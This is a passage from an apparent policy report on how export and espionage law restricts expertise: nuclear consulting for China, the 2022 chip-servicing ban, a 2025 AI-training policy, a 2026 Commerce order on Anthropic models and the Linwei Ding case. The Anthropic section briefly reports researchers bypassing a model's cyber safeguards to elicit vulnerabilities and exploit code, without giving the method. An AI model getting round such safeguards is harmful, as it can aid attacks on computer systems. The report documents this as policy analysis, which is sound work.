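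If the allegations are true, both men had already taught a good deal before prosecutors charged them. China first landed a jet on an aircraft carrier in November 2012, the last month of Duggan's alleged offences. No public evidence shows that he contributed to the landing, but if he did, the indictment came almost five years too late to prevent it. Brown had allegedly been teaching for about two years. His arrest may still have prevented further teaching, because he had written that he hoped the programme would last at least five more years.

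### Allen Ho and the licensing of nuclear help

Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho was a nuclear engineer and naturalised American who ran a small consulting firm from his house in Delaware. He also advised the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Company (CGNPC), the country's largest nuclear power company. For years he found American specialists to answer its engineers' questions.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) quotes many of the emails, which show in unusual detail how a market in expertise works. In 2009 Ho asked a fuel designer to help him find experienced people, retired or still employed, but to keep quiet so as not to alert the designer's company. Ho signed contracts with the experts, arranged their trips to China and paid them. In 2012 one of them told Ho what he could offer beyond his old employer's usual presentations, and said he was adding to the list "as I continue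 to review in my mind my past work". Another spent months helping a CGNPC employee find errors in software that models nuclear fuel, and the employee thanked him for being "a real good teacher".

None of them supplied any nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Act forbids "any person" to engage, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorisation. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium with more than the natural 0.711 percent of uranium-235. Power reactors burn enriched uranium and make plutonium as they run, so an engineer who helps design a reactor's fuel is indirectly helping to produce special nuclear material, even if everyone involved intends only to generate electricity.

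The detailed rules are in Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations. If a foreign utility asks an American fuel engineer for advice, she first has to check whether the rules cover the work. They cover reactor development, fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, among other activities. She then checks the exemptions, which include publicly available information, the results of fundamental research, uranium mining and fusion reactors. Exports that another agency, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has already licensed don't need a second licence from the Energy Department.

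If no exemption applies, whether the engineer needs permission depends partly on where the utility is. The Energy Department keeps a list of trusted destinations, including most of America's allies, where a general authorisation covers ordinary reactor help. The engineer can help a utility in one of them without asking first, but must report the work within 30 days of starting. Help with enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive technologies needs specific authorisation whatever the country.

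China is not on the list, so the engineer must apply for specific authorisation to work there, describing what she will provide and to whom. The Energy Secretary can approve the work only after finding that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the Secretary must also consult the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They consider, among other things, whether the country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, whether international inspectors monitor its facilities, and whether it could easily get the same help elsewhere. The US government usually also wants the foreign government to promise in writing that it will use the technology peacefully and not pass it on.

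The rules are lighter for some safety work. Someone can help with a radiological emergency under a general authorisation, and advice on the safe operation of an inspected civilian reactor can go through a shorter approval. These routes might be a model for AI rules that leave safety work alone, though a safety-related job title doesn't protect an expert from prosecution. Ching Ning Guey, one of the engineers who helped CGNPC, pleaded guilty under the Atomic Energy Act even though he specialised in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a plant is to have an accident.

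Investigators uncovered the scheme through Guey, who worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* (2017) reports that he admitted to the utility's inspector general that he had supplied sensitive information, that the utility then contacted the FBI, and that he cooperated under a plea deal in 2015. In December 2015 Ho posted a cheque for $15,555.20 to an engineer in Tennessee for work done in 2013 and 2014. The indictment does not name the engineer, but he is evidently Guey, who was probably already helping the investigators by then.

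Prosecutors charged Ho in April 2016 with a conspiracy dating to 1997. They first alleged that he intended to give China an advantage, an intent that can raise the maximum sentence from ten years to life. He pleaded guilty in January 2017 to a version of the charge that omitted that intent, after his lawyers argued that he had wanted to make money and lower the cost of Chinese nuclear power. He received 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* (2017).

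According to King's College London, he acknowledged in his plea agreement that he knew he needed authorisation, having discussed the work with Energy Department officials. Some of his recruits were less sure about the law. In 2009 one wrote that they should check for legal problems before taking part in a technology transfer to China, but went anyway the following year.

CGNPC wanted to design and build reactor components faster and more cheaply. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time it saved, but its engineers had been getting answers for years and kept what they had learned. The United States could still refuse further help, and in October 2018 the Energy Department announced a presumption of denial for any new authorisation involving the company, citing the indictment as a reason.

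### How late the charges came

| Case | Charged conduct | First charges | From first act to charges | From last act to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baier, Adams and Gericke | January 2016 to November 2019 | September 2021 | 5 years 8 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Duggan (alleged) | November 2009 to November 2012 | September 2017 | 7 years 10 months | 4 years 10 months |
| Brown (alleged) | August 2023 to February 2026 | February 2026 | 2 years 6 months | Weeks |
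| Ho | 1997 to April 2016 | April 2016 | About 19 years | None |

Brown's case was the quickest, and it still took two and a half years. These delays matter more because AI changes quickly. If someone had started illegally training models in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, and prosecutors had taken as long to charge her as they took to charge Baier, she would have faced charges in September 2026.

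The usual five-year limit on federal prosecutions also means that an offender who stops early and stays quiet may never face charges. Prosecutors charged Duggan two months before the limit would have expired for his last alleged acts. Baier agreed to suspend the time limit on the State Department's civil case, and the department counted this in his favour.

The known leads came from a hacker's correspondence, an employer's internal investigator and a former colleague who talked to journalists. None came from the licensing systems, through which officials learn only about people who apply. Licences can still limit what people do. CyberPoint's approval formally barred its staff from targeting Americans, and that condition no longer applied when they moved to an employer without such approval. Some pilots and engineers may also have turned down offers because a lawyer told them the work was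 illegal, and those refusals don't appear in criminal records. But a government that wants to stop a dangerous AI project before it finishes would need a way to detect it that doesn't depend on applicants or informers.

### Materials, customers and former employers

Nuclear law starts from a material with fixed properties, such as plutonium, that a laboratory can identify, and extends the duty to related reactor designs, software and slides. An AI rule could start from a threshold of computing power in the same way, but officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, because the same amount of computing trains a better model as methods improve. Each time they lowered it, some researchers would need a licence for work they had lawfully done without one the month before.

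Baier's work is the closest of the three to an AI engineer's. He needed computers, software and a capable team, but no factory or rare material that could have exposed the project. An engineer who adapts an AI model to break into phones for a foreign intelligence agency would probably be providing much the same defense service.

All these offences also needed a foreign element, so none of these laws would stop a company from training a dangerous model in California for its own use. A law against that would need a different basis, and investigators would lose much of the evidence that helped them in these cases, such as flights, visas, foreign contracts and payments for consulting trips. But the suspects, the computers and the payroll records would all be within reach of a search warrant, whereas the FBI had to wait for Brown to come home.

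Past government employment matters less in law than it seems from these cases. The rule on defense services also applies to civilians who never served, and most of Ho's recruits came from private industry. Government service mainly makes the rules easier to enforce, because the state knows who held which job and can tell people their obligations when they leave. AI companies have similar records of their own staff but little power over where they go next. California, where several of the largest AI laboratories are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

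A legislature could itself impose a waiting period on people who leave certain named jobs at AI companies, as Congress did with intelligence positions. A rule against working for certain foreign governments for 30 months would be fairly simple to write. A domestic rule would have to specify which American laboratories a researcher may not join, and for most of the people it covered, those would be the only remaining employers who wanted their skills.

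## The 2022 ban on Americans helping Chinese chipmakers

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that, from 12 October, US persons would need a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even if everything they worked with was foreign and outside American export control. Within a week of the announcement, several companies had told American staff to stop work that might violate the rule, whereas prosecutors had taken years to charge Baier and Ho.

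### From weapons to chips

The law firm BCLP's note *Don’t forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* explains that Section 744.6 had long barred US persons from supporting work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. In March 2021 Commerce defined "support" and extended the ban to supporting military intelligence services in China and a few other countries. These prohibitions generally applied only to people who knew their work might support such weapons or services, and an engineer in a Chinese memory-chip factory usually doesn't know that.

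The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the EAR, argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that this test no longer worked. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately mixes civilian and defence industry, so an outsider can rarely tell where a chip will end up. The Bureau could already notify individuals that an activity needed a licence. It now notified all US persons at once by writing the notice into the regulation. It reasoned that advanced chips are useful for modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles, so helping to make them could count as support for weapons, and officials don't have to show that any chip was used in one.

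Section 744.6 closed a gap by covering items that American export law did not otherwise reach. Another part of the same package, section 744.23, controlled American tools, parts and software bound for these factories. From 12 October 2022, for example, a US citizen working for a Japanese toolmaker needed an American licence, because of her citizenship, to repair a Japanese machine in an advanced chip factory in Shanghai, even if Japan allowed the repair.

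A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gathered the technical thresholds into one definition. Advanced chips included processors made at the 16/14-nanometre level or below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The engineer also needed a licence if she was delivering or repairing certain listed equipment and did not know whether the factory made advanced chips.

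She would probably not have got a license, because the Bureau reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. It estimated that the rule's main clause would produce five extra applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced computing items. Presumably it expected people to stop the work rather than apply for a license.

### Which acts count

The general definition of support includes any employment. If it had applied in full to chips, a US citizen could hardly have kept any job at an advanced Chinese chipmaker. Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that the new restrictions did not mention employment but might cover it.

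The Commerce Department's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), published on 28 October, clarified which activities required a licence. US persons needed one to authorise the shipment of an item to an advanced chip factory, deliver it, or service it there. Clerical staff did not need one to arrange shipping, prepare financial documents or carry out somebody else's decision, unless they knew of a violation. The requirement also excluded development and production work "not directly related" to providing or servicing specific items.

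That is much narrower than a ban on working for Chinese chipmakers. An American who runs experiments to reduce defects at a Chinese factory apparently needs no licence under the chip clauses if she never approves a purchase, delivers anything or repairs a machine. But an "item" can be software or technical information, so sending the factory a foreign toolmaker's unpublished process could count as a delivery. The Bureau also warned that people who had acquired controlled technology in the United States might need a licence to release it to Chinese nationals.

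The clarification came sixteen days after the ban took effect. Trade lawyers writing in JD Supra's *Just the Facts* said it would have been useful to know on October 7.

Under the 2022 guidance, the "facility" covered by the rule is a single building. If a company makes 14-nanometre chips in one building and 28-nanometre chips in another on the same campus, an American may service machines in the 28-nanometre building. If both production lines share a building, the rule covers the whole building.

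In its 2023 responses to public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that clerical staff could take orders, send invoices and refer business to non-American colleagues, but a manager who decided to make a restricted shipment needed a licence. Officials would consider what executives knew or should have known, and a company that kept information from its American officers to avoid the rule might be breaking it. An American at a multinational might comply "by simply excluding themselves" from the restricted work. The rule therefore does not necessarily stop the work, and the Chinese factory loses very little if a Dutch or Korean colleague can do it equally well.

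### Exemptions for allied companies

One commenter noted that no American ally had told its own citizens that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to supporting weapons. Commerce had also come to worry that the rule gave allied companies a reason not to employ Americans. In November 2023, Commerce began exempting people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country, unless Chinese or certain other owners held a majority stake in the company.

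The engineer at the Japanese toolmaker could now repair the machine in Shanghai without a licence under this section. If she did the same work as a freelancer for a Chinese company, she would still need one. The exemption covers only individuals, so an American toolmaker is still a US person and has to comply as a company. In practice, the individuals who still need a licence are mainly Americans who work for Chinese firms.

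Other changes widened the rule in some ways and narrowed it in others. Commerce extended it to Macau in January 2023 and to other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Belarus, that November. The original rule also covered foreign-owned factories in China. According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the main clauses in force in August 2026 cover only factories whose owner or ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another of the listed countries. The section was last amended in January 2025. Commerce has also applied it to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed restricting Americans' support for a wider range of foreign military and intelligence bodies, but the August 2026 text does not include that expansion.

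### Who stopped work in October 2022

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, gave the clearest order. *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) cites a Bloomberg report that ASML told its US-based staff on 12 October to stop all engagement with Chinese customers. *The US Talents Sanctions* (RSIS, 2022), a commentary from a Singapore university, dates the message to 7 October and adds that it covered direct and indirect servicing, shipping and support.

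The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research temporarily cut ties with Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest memory-chip maker, according to RSIS. BNN Bloomberg's *US chip suppliers pull back from China’s Yangtze Memory after Biden ban* (2022) also reported that American suppliers withdrew. The evidence is weaker for Applied Materials, a third American toolmaker. Gordon reproduced a social media post by Hao Hong, a market analyst, who wrote that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were pulling out American staff.

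Chinese companies acted too. Naura, a Beijing equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately, according to a single source cited in *Tech war* (Che, 2022). YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, and several had already gone, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. The number of people involved was not publicly known.

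Gordon, citing Nikkei Asia, wrote that the rule "could affect" hundreds of executives and professionals with US citizenship, an estimate that has been widely repeated. Cao reviewed executive profiles at listed Chinese chip companies and found "dozens" of American citizens. Neither figure is a count of people who resigned or stopped work. A South China Morning Post article reposted by Communications Today noted that no Chinese company had published how many Americans it employed.

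Some of the work that stopped was probably legal. American engineers at Naura, an equipment maker, were developing components and machinery, and much of that research may have needed no licence under the guidance that Commerce published two weeks later. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it regretted that companies had paused activities its October 2022 package did not restrict, although it was answering a complaint about supply chains in general.

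### AMEC and its founder

Gerald Yin worked in Silicon Valley for about two decades and became a US citizen. In 2004 he founded Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) in Shanghai. The company makes machines that etch microscopic circuits into silicon wafers. Like Yin, several of its leaders had studied or worked in the United States.

In its first public response, in October 2022, AMEC denied that much had changed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business operating normal*. The company also said that its American executives had received no advance notice of the restrictions and that recent share sales by two of them were unrelated to the rule.

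Three directors left the board a few months later. Zhang, in *Tech war*, identified two of them, Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, as naturalised US citizens. Both cited "personal reasons" for leaving. The third, Fan Xiaoning, was a Chinese citizen, so the rule cannot directly explain his departure. Huang gave up all his positions, while Du stayed on as deputy general manager and a "core technical" employee.

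Around September 2024 two more US citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, left AMEC's official list of core technical personnel, reducing it from nine names to seven. *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* (Shen) reports that they also gave personal reasons and remained employees. Ni was no longer a vice-president. AMEC did not specify their new positions and said the changes would not significantly harm its research.

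These moves look like compliance, because a director or vice-president may well approve shipments, which is one of the acts the rule restricts. But outsiders can see only the titles. Du, Ni and Yang may have changed their daily work, or they may have given up little besides their formal authority. Either could be lawful, depending on what their work involves.

Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reported that Yin had instead renounced his US citizenship and restored his Chinese nationality. A machine-generated digest published with the article adds that AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as American and its report for 2024, published in April 2025, listed him as Chinese.

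In January 2026 AMEC disclosed that Yin planned to sell 0.046 percent of the company, about a fourteenth of his 0.664 percent stake, to pay taxes connected with the change. The shares were worth roughly 100 million yuan ($14 million), based on the market value of 220.8 billion yuan given in Caixin's digest.

The digest links Yin's decision to the rule and the wider conflict over technology. That is plausible, since the rule made it awkward for an American to run a company like his. According to Caixin, though, the disclosure cited only his restored citizenship and the taxes. He was about 80 and had spent two decades building a business in the country where he was born, so he may have had other reasons.

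### Did it slow Chinese chipmaking?

The rule clearly moved people. Its effect on chip production is much harder to establish.

In a November 2022 commentary, five weeks after the announcement, RSIS predicted that the restrictions on US persons might "cripple" the industry in the short run through shortages of equipment, researchers and managers. It also cited a projection that China would be short of about 250,000 chip specialists in 2022. Even if several hundred Americans had left, they would have added less than half a percent to that shortage. A large effect would have to come from their seniority or from knowledge that few others in China had, which is possible given how many of them ran companies or research teams.

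Share prices from the time can't isolate the effect of the rule on US persons either, because investors were reacting to everything Commerce had announced. BNN Bloomberg reported that shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, fell 9.3 percent over three days, and that Naura's fell by the daily limit two days running. *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists almost 20 changes. Equipment controls started on 7 October, the rule on US persons on 12 October, and most of the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October. These staggered dates don't help much in separating the effects, because companies learned of all the changes together.

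The equipment controls may explain some of the departures. KLA and Lam sell American machines that need American parts and technical information, which section 744.23 restricted regardless of who delivered them. Many of their service engineers would probably have had to leave advanced factories even if section 744.6 had never changed. ASML is a better test of section 744.6 because most of its machines come from the Netherlands. Its non-American staff could keep servicing them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted in 2026 that the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, including equipment the companies could no longer sell there.

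AMEC's results show how the two kinds of control can work against each other. Its revenue kept growing after most of the changes among its American leaders, rising 43.9 percent year on year in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's digest. But Chinese factories that could no longer buy American machines had a strong reason to buy AMEC's, and that extra demand could have hidden any damage to its research. According to Yin, AMEC had reached "basic autonomy" in key technologies by the summer of 2024, though the quality of Chinese technology still lagged foreign standards.

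A better study would compare Chinese companies that lost the same access to foreign equipment but employed different numbers of Americans. It would need staff figures that Chinese companies had not published in 2022. Until someone does such a study, the rule is good evidence that a government can quickly make people stop work, but only weak evidence that this delays a national industry.

American legislators have since focused on the servicing of chip tools by people of any nationality. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, by the policy consultancy Capstone, argues that chip tools need such frequent and complex maintenance that a servicing ban could degrade China's existing machines over time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have the administration press allied governments to require licences for servicing at listed Chinese facilities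 and to deny those licences. The Next Web reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the bill, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their rules before the United States acted alone.

### Why people complied so fast

Most of the affected people worked for a small number of known companies. Listed Chinese firms publish profiles of their executives, and AMEC's website gives the nationality of everyone involved in its corporate governance. A Commerce Department official could therefore identify many of the most important Americans in the industry from public sources. Chip factories are also large and hard to hide, and their suppliers know a good deal about what each one can make.

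Companies then did most of the enforcing. ASML sent affected engineers a message telling them to stop, so they did not have to read the regulation, find a lawyer and decide whether to risk their careers. American toolmakers could be held liable themselves. Naura and YMTC were not US persons, but they relied on foreign suppliers and had reason to fear further sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said explicitly that it could put foreigners who directed US persons in such work on the Entity List, its list of parties that need special licences to receive American goods.

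The ban had these effects without many prosecutions. Kharon, a compliance data company, reviewed chip enforcement cases in 2026 and found that almost all involved sending items to SMIC. The threat of prosecution was enough to make companies with a great deal to lose comply, and some stopped more work than the ban required.

An AI rule could reproduce part of this. A handful of companies employ most of the people who train frontier models, and they could reassign staff as quickly as ASML did. But the chip rule, as Commerce clarified it, applies to people who approve, deliver or service particular items. An equivalent rule for AI might cover an engineer who maintains a data centre's computers but not a colleague who devises a better training method. To cover that colleague, a legislature would have to describe intellectual work directly, which would make the rule less clear than one about machines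 in a particular building.

### When people change nationality

Once Yin gave up his US citizenship, section 744.6 stopped applying to his future work in China, where he kept his position and his knowledge. The United States thus lost its most direct legal means of restricting one of the industry's most experienced people. The rule would apply to him again if he visited the United States, and other export controls still cover American technology he might pass on. Commerce could also sanction AMEC.

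A rule based on nationality therefore affects people differently depending on where their commitments are. An American with a house and children in California has good reason to leave a Chinese employer. Someone who has built a company in Shanghai may prefer to give up US citizenship, and people willing to do that are likely to be among those who matter most to the Chinese industry. RSIS raised the possibility that the restrictions would also discourage Chinese chip specialists studying overseas from going home. If so, they helped the United States keep some talent. But a student who wanted to work in China now had a reason not to become a US citizen first.

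Renouncing citizenship would be less useful to someone who wanted to keep working at an American AI company, because "US person" includes anyone in the United States. She would also have to leave the country, which is all a foreign colleague without a green card would have to do.

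## Export law reaches the people who build AI, 2025 and 2026

The 2022 chip rule covers Americans who service machines in Chinese factories, but not those who develop better ways to train AI models. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that export law could also cover work on AI training if the person doing it knew it would help Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for China's benefit, though the judge later threw out half the counts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, away from its two newest models.

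### A job offer from Shenzhen

In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that access to advanced chips for AI training could help China, and other countries under American arms embargoes, with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement lists three activities that may need a licence. Two concern chips, such as exporting them to a data-centre company that will train models for Chinese customers. The third concerns the work of US persons, who may need a licence for "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist the training of AI models for a party headquartered in one of those countries.

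The Bureau restricts all three activities only when the person has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence. Without that condition, the clause would cover almost any technical job at a Chinese AI company. The rule therefore applies only if an engineer knows both whom she is training the model for and what they will do with it. Under the usual EAR test for knowledge, awareness of a high probability is enough, and deliberate ignorance is no excuse.

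Suppose the engineer who can train a model with a tenth of the chips is a US citizen, and a company headquartered in Shenzhen offers her a job in its Singapore office. She would work on a general language model that the company sells to shops and schools. The rule applies to her in Singapore because of her citizenship, and the company counts as Chinese because of its headquarters. Her work would plainly assist training. The clause on people doesn't mention chips, so on its wording it would apply even if the company used only Chinese processors. But she knows of no weapons or intelligence use, so she can take the job without a licence under this policy.

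Six months later, her manager asks her to retrain the model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs for a customer she recognises as a branch of Chinese military intelligence. She now needs a licence to do that work. She would still need one if she had told her manager that she would rather not hear customers' names.

The case is harder if the manager says only that the customer is a research institute, and the photographs show ports and airfields. She would have to decide whether that amounts to a high probability of military use, and a reasonable person could decide either way. The Bureau had dropped the knowledge test from its chip rule because such judgements are hard to make. It kept the test for AI training, although a language model is at least as hard to track as a chip. The policy therefore covers more kinds of work than the chip rule, including purely intellectual work,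 but applies only to people who know about the military use or come close to knowing.

The Bureau also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if nobody had violated the EAR. A Chinese company that depends on American goods therefore has a reason to turn down military customers, or at least keep them away from its American staff.

The policy apparently still stands. The Bureau has kept the statement on its website, and the text of section 744.6 did not change between January 2025 and August 2026. Withdrawing the statement might have little effect, because it mainly explains how existing bans on supporting weapons and military intelligence apply to AI.

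There is no well-known case of Commerce penalising an individual for helping to train a Chinese model. The clause may still deter people, because a cautious lawyer who read it would probably advise an American against taking the Shenzhen job altogether.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

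Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and that nobody had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models before.

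The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. By that reasoning, Anthropic would be exporting Mythos 5 to Canada if a Canadian researcher opened it in the company's San Francisco office.

The order covered both researchers and customers, but the reasoning fits researchers better. A researcher may be able to see the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that training produces and that someone would need to run a copy. A customer gets answers but never receives the model. To call that an export, the government has to treat either the answer or the use of a distant computer as a transfer of technology, which is much harder to justify.

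The order may also have been broader than the usual rule in its treatment of permanent residents and protected refugees. They are US persons, so showing them controlled technology is not normally a deemed export. Anthropic's description of the order includes no exception for them, so it is unclear whether an employee with a green card could keep using the models.

Commerce seems to have acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that a particular item now needs a licence. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, described the order that way and traced it to the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR. HSF Kramer treats the order as part of the Bureau's growing use of such letters, one of which restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2025. A letter takes effect at once, without public consultation or a published rule, so Commerce can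 control a new model quickly, but outsiders can't easily check its reasoning.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic turned them off for every customer that evening. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A U.S. billing address does not establish that a customer is American.

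The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to phrase requests that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic.

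There is a decent argument for acting quickly on such a report. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. An official who learned three days after the release that someone had bypassed the safeguards could not yet know how broadly the method worked. If it worked for everything, anyone with a subscription would have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

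Anthropic answered that the method was narrow. It said that when it repeated the Amazon researchers' work, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. It argued that no safeguard in the industry was perfect, so a general standard of recalling models over bypasses like this one would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but other people can test its claim about the weaker models. It also reported that government researchers who had examined the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

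The company also objected to the procedure. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. HSF Kramer complains that the order is inconsistent with an executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier. That executive order invited AI companies to submit powerful models for government review before release, and expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic had shown the government its model in advance and still received an order that same week. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be if a company that refuses it might receive the same kind of letter.

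A more basic objection is that the order didn't fit the danger. If Fable 5 could help someone break into a hospital's computers, it could help an American criminal as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not restrict the American. It did bar a British security researcher at Anthropic whose job might have been to fix the problem. Nationality is a sensible dividing line for keeping a technology from a rival state, but much less so when the worry is that the technology is unsafe in anybody's hands.

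### How the order ended

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the report rather than going to court. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to the company, the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interfered more often with harmless coding work. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

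Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments bind the company and impose no duties on individual researchers. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

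Neither of Anthropic's statements gives the number of foreign employees who lost access, or explains whether American staff kept using the models internally while the public could not. If they did, the team that built the new classifier may have had to work without some of its members, or with members who couldn't run the model they were trying to protect. An AI company can manage for 18 days with part of its staff locked out, but under an order lasting several months it would have to move foreign researchers to other work, and some would presumably leave.

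Customers' employees had the same problem. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government, alleging that its business was seriously damaged when its teams in Canada lost access. HSF Kramer also points out that on international teams, an American who is allowed to use a model might not be allowed to share it with a foreign colleague in the same office.

After the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. In its alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks too. A company that knows its users' nationalities could comply with a similar order without suspending access for Americans. It would also hold sensitive data on a very large number of people, most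 of whom use its service for ordinary tasks.

### Linwei Ding and the proof of purpose

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes how he pasted text into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By the spring of 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, roughly 14,000 pages. More than 2,000 of the pages contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips, the networks that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*.

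Within about a month of the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese firm. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In December he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned from Google less than two weeks later.

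According to The Wire China, his lawyers said he was planning a start-up before leaving his job, as other Silicon Valley employees do, and that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he ever passed the secrets to anybody.

Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload and about ten weeks after he resigned. That was faster than in most of the cases against hackers, pilots and nuclear engineers, probably because the victim was a large company with good computer records and a strong interest in cooperating. The final indictment divided the material into seven categories of trade secrets and charged him with one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

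A person can be guilty of stealing trade secrets while working entirely for himself. To convict him of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison per count instead of 10, prosecutors must prove he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. In 2025 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, read that requirement fairly generously to the prosecution. He held that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft and that the thief need not have handed anything over, Courthouse News reported. But that June he also called it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

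After the trial, the main problem was the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, when he uploaded the files. Their best evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did in the autumn. The prosecutors replied that he had been planning a partnership with state bodies from the start, and that the uploads and the December download were parts of one continuing crime. Chhabria told them they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

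On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes his reasoning that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be connected with the government and that nothing indicated Ding meant to give it the secrets. Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

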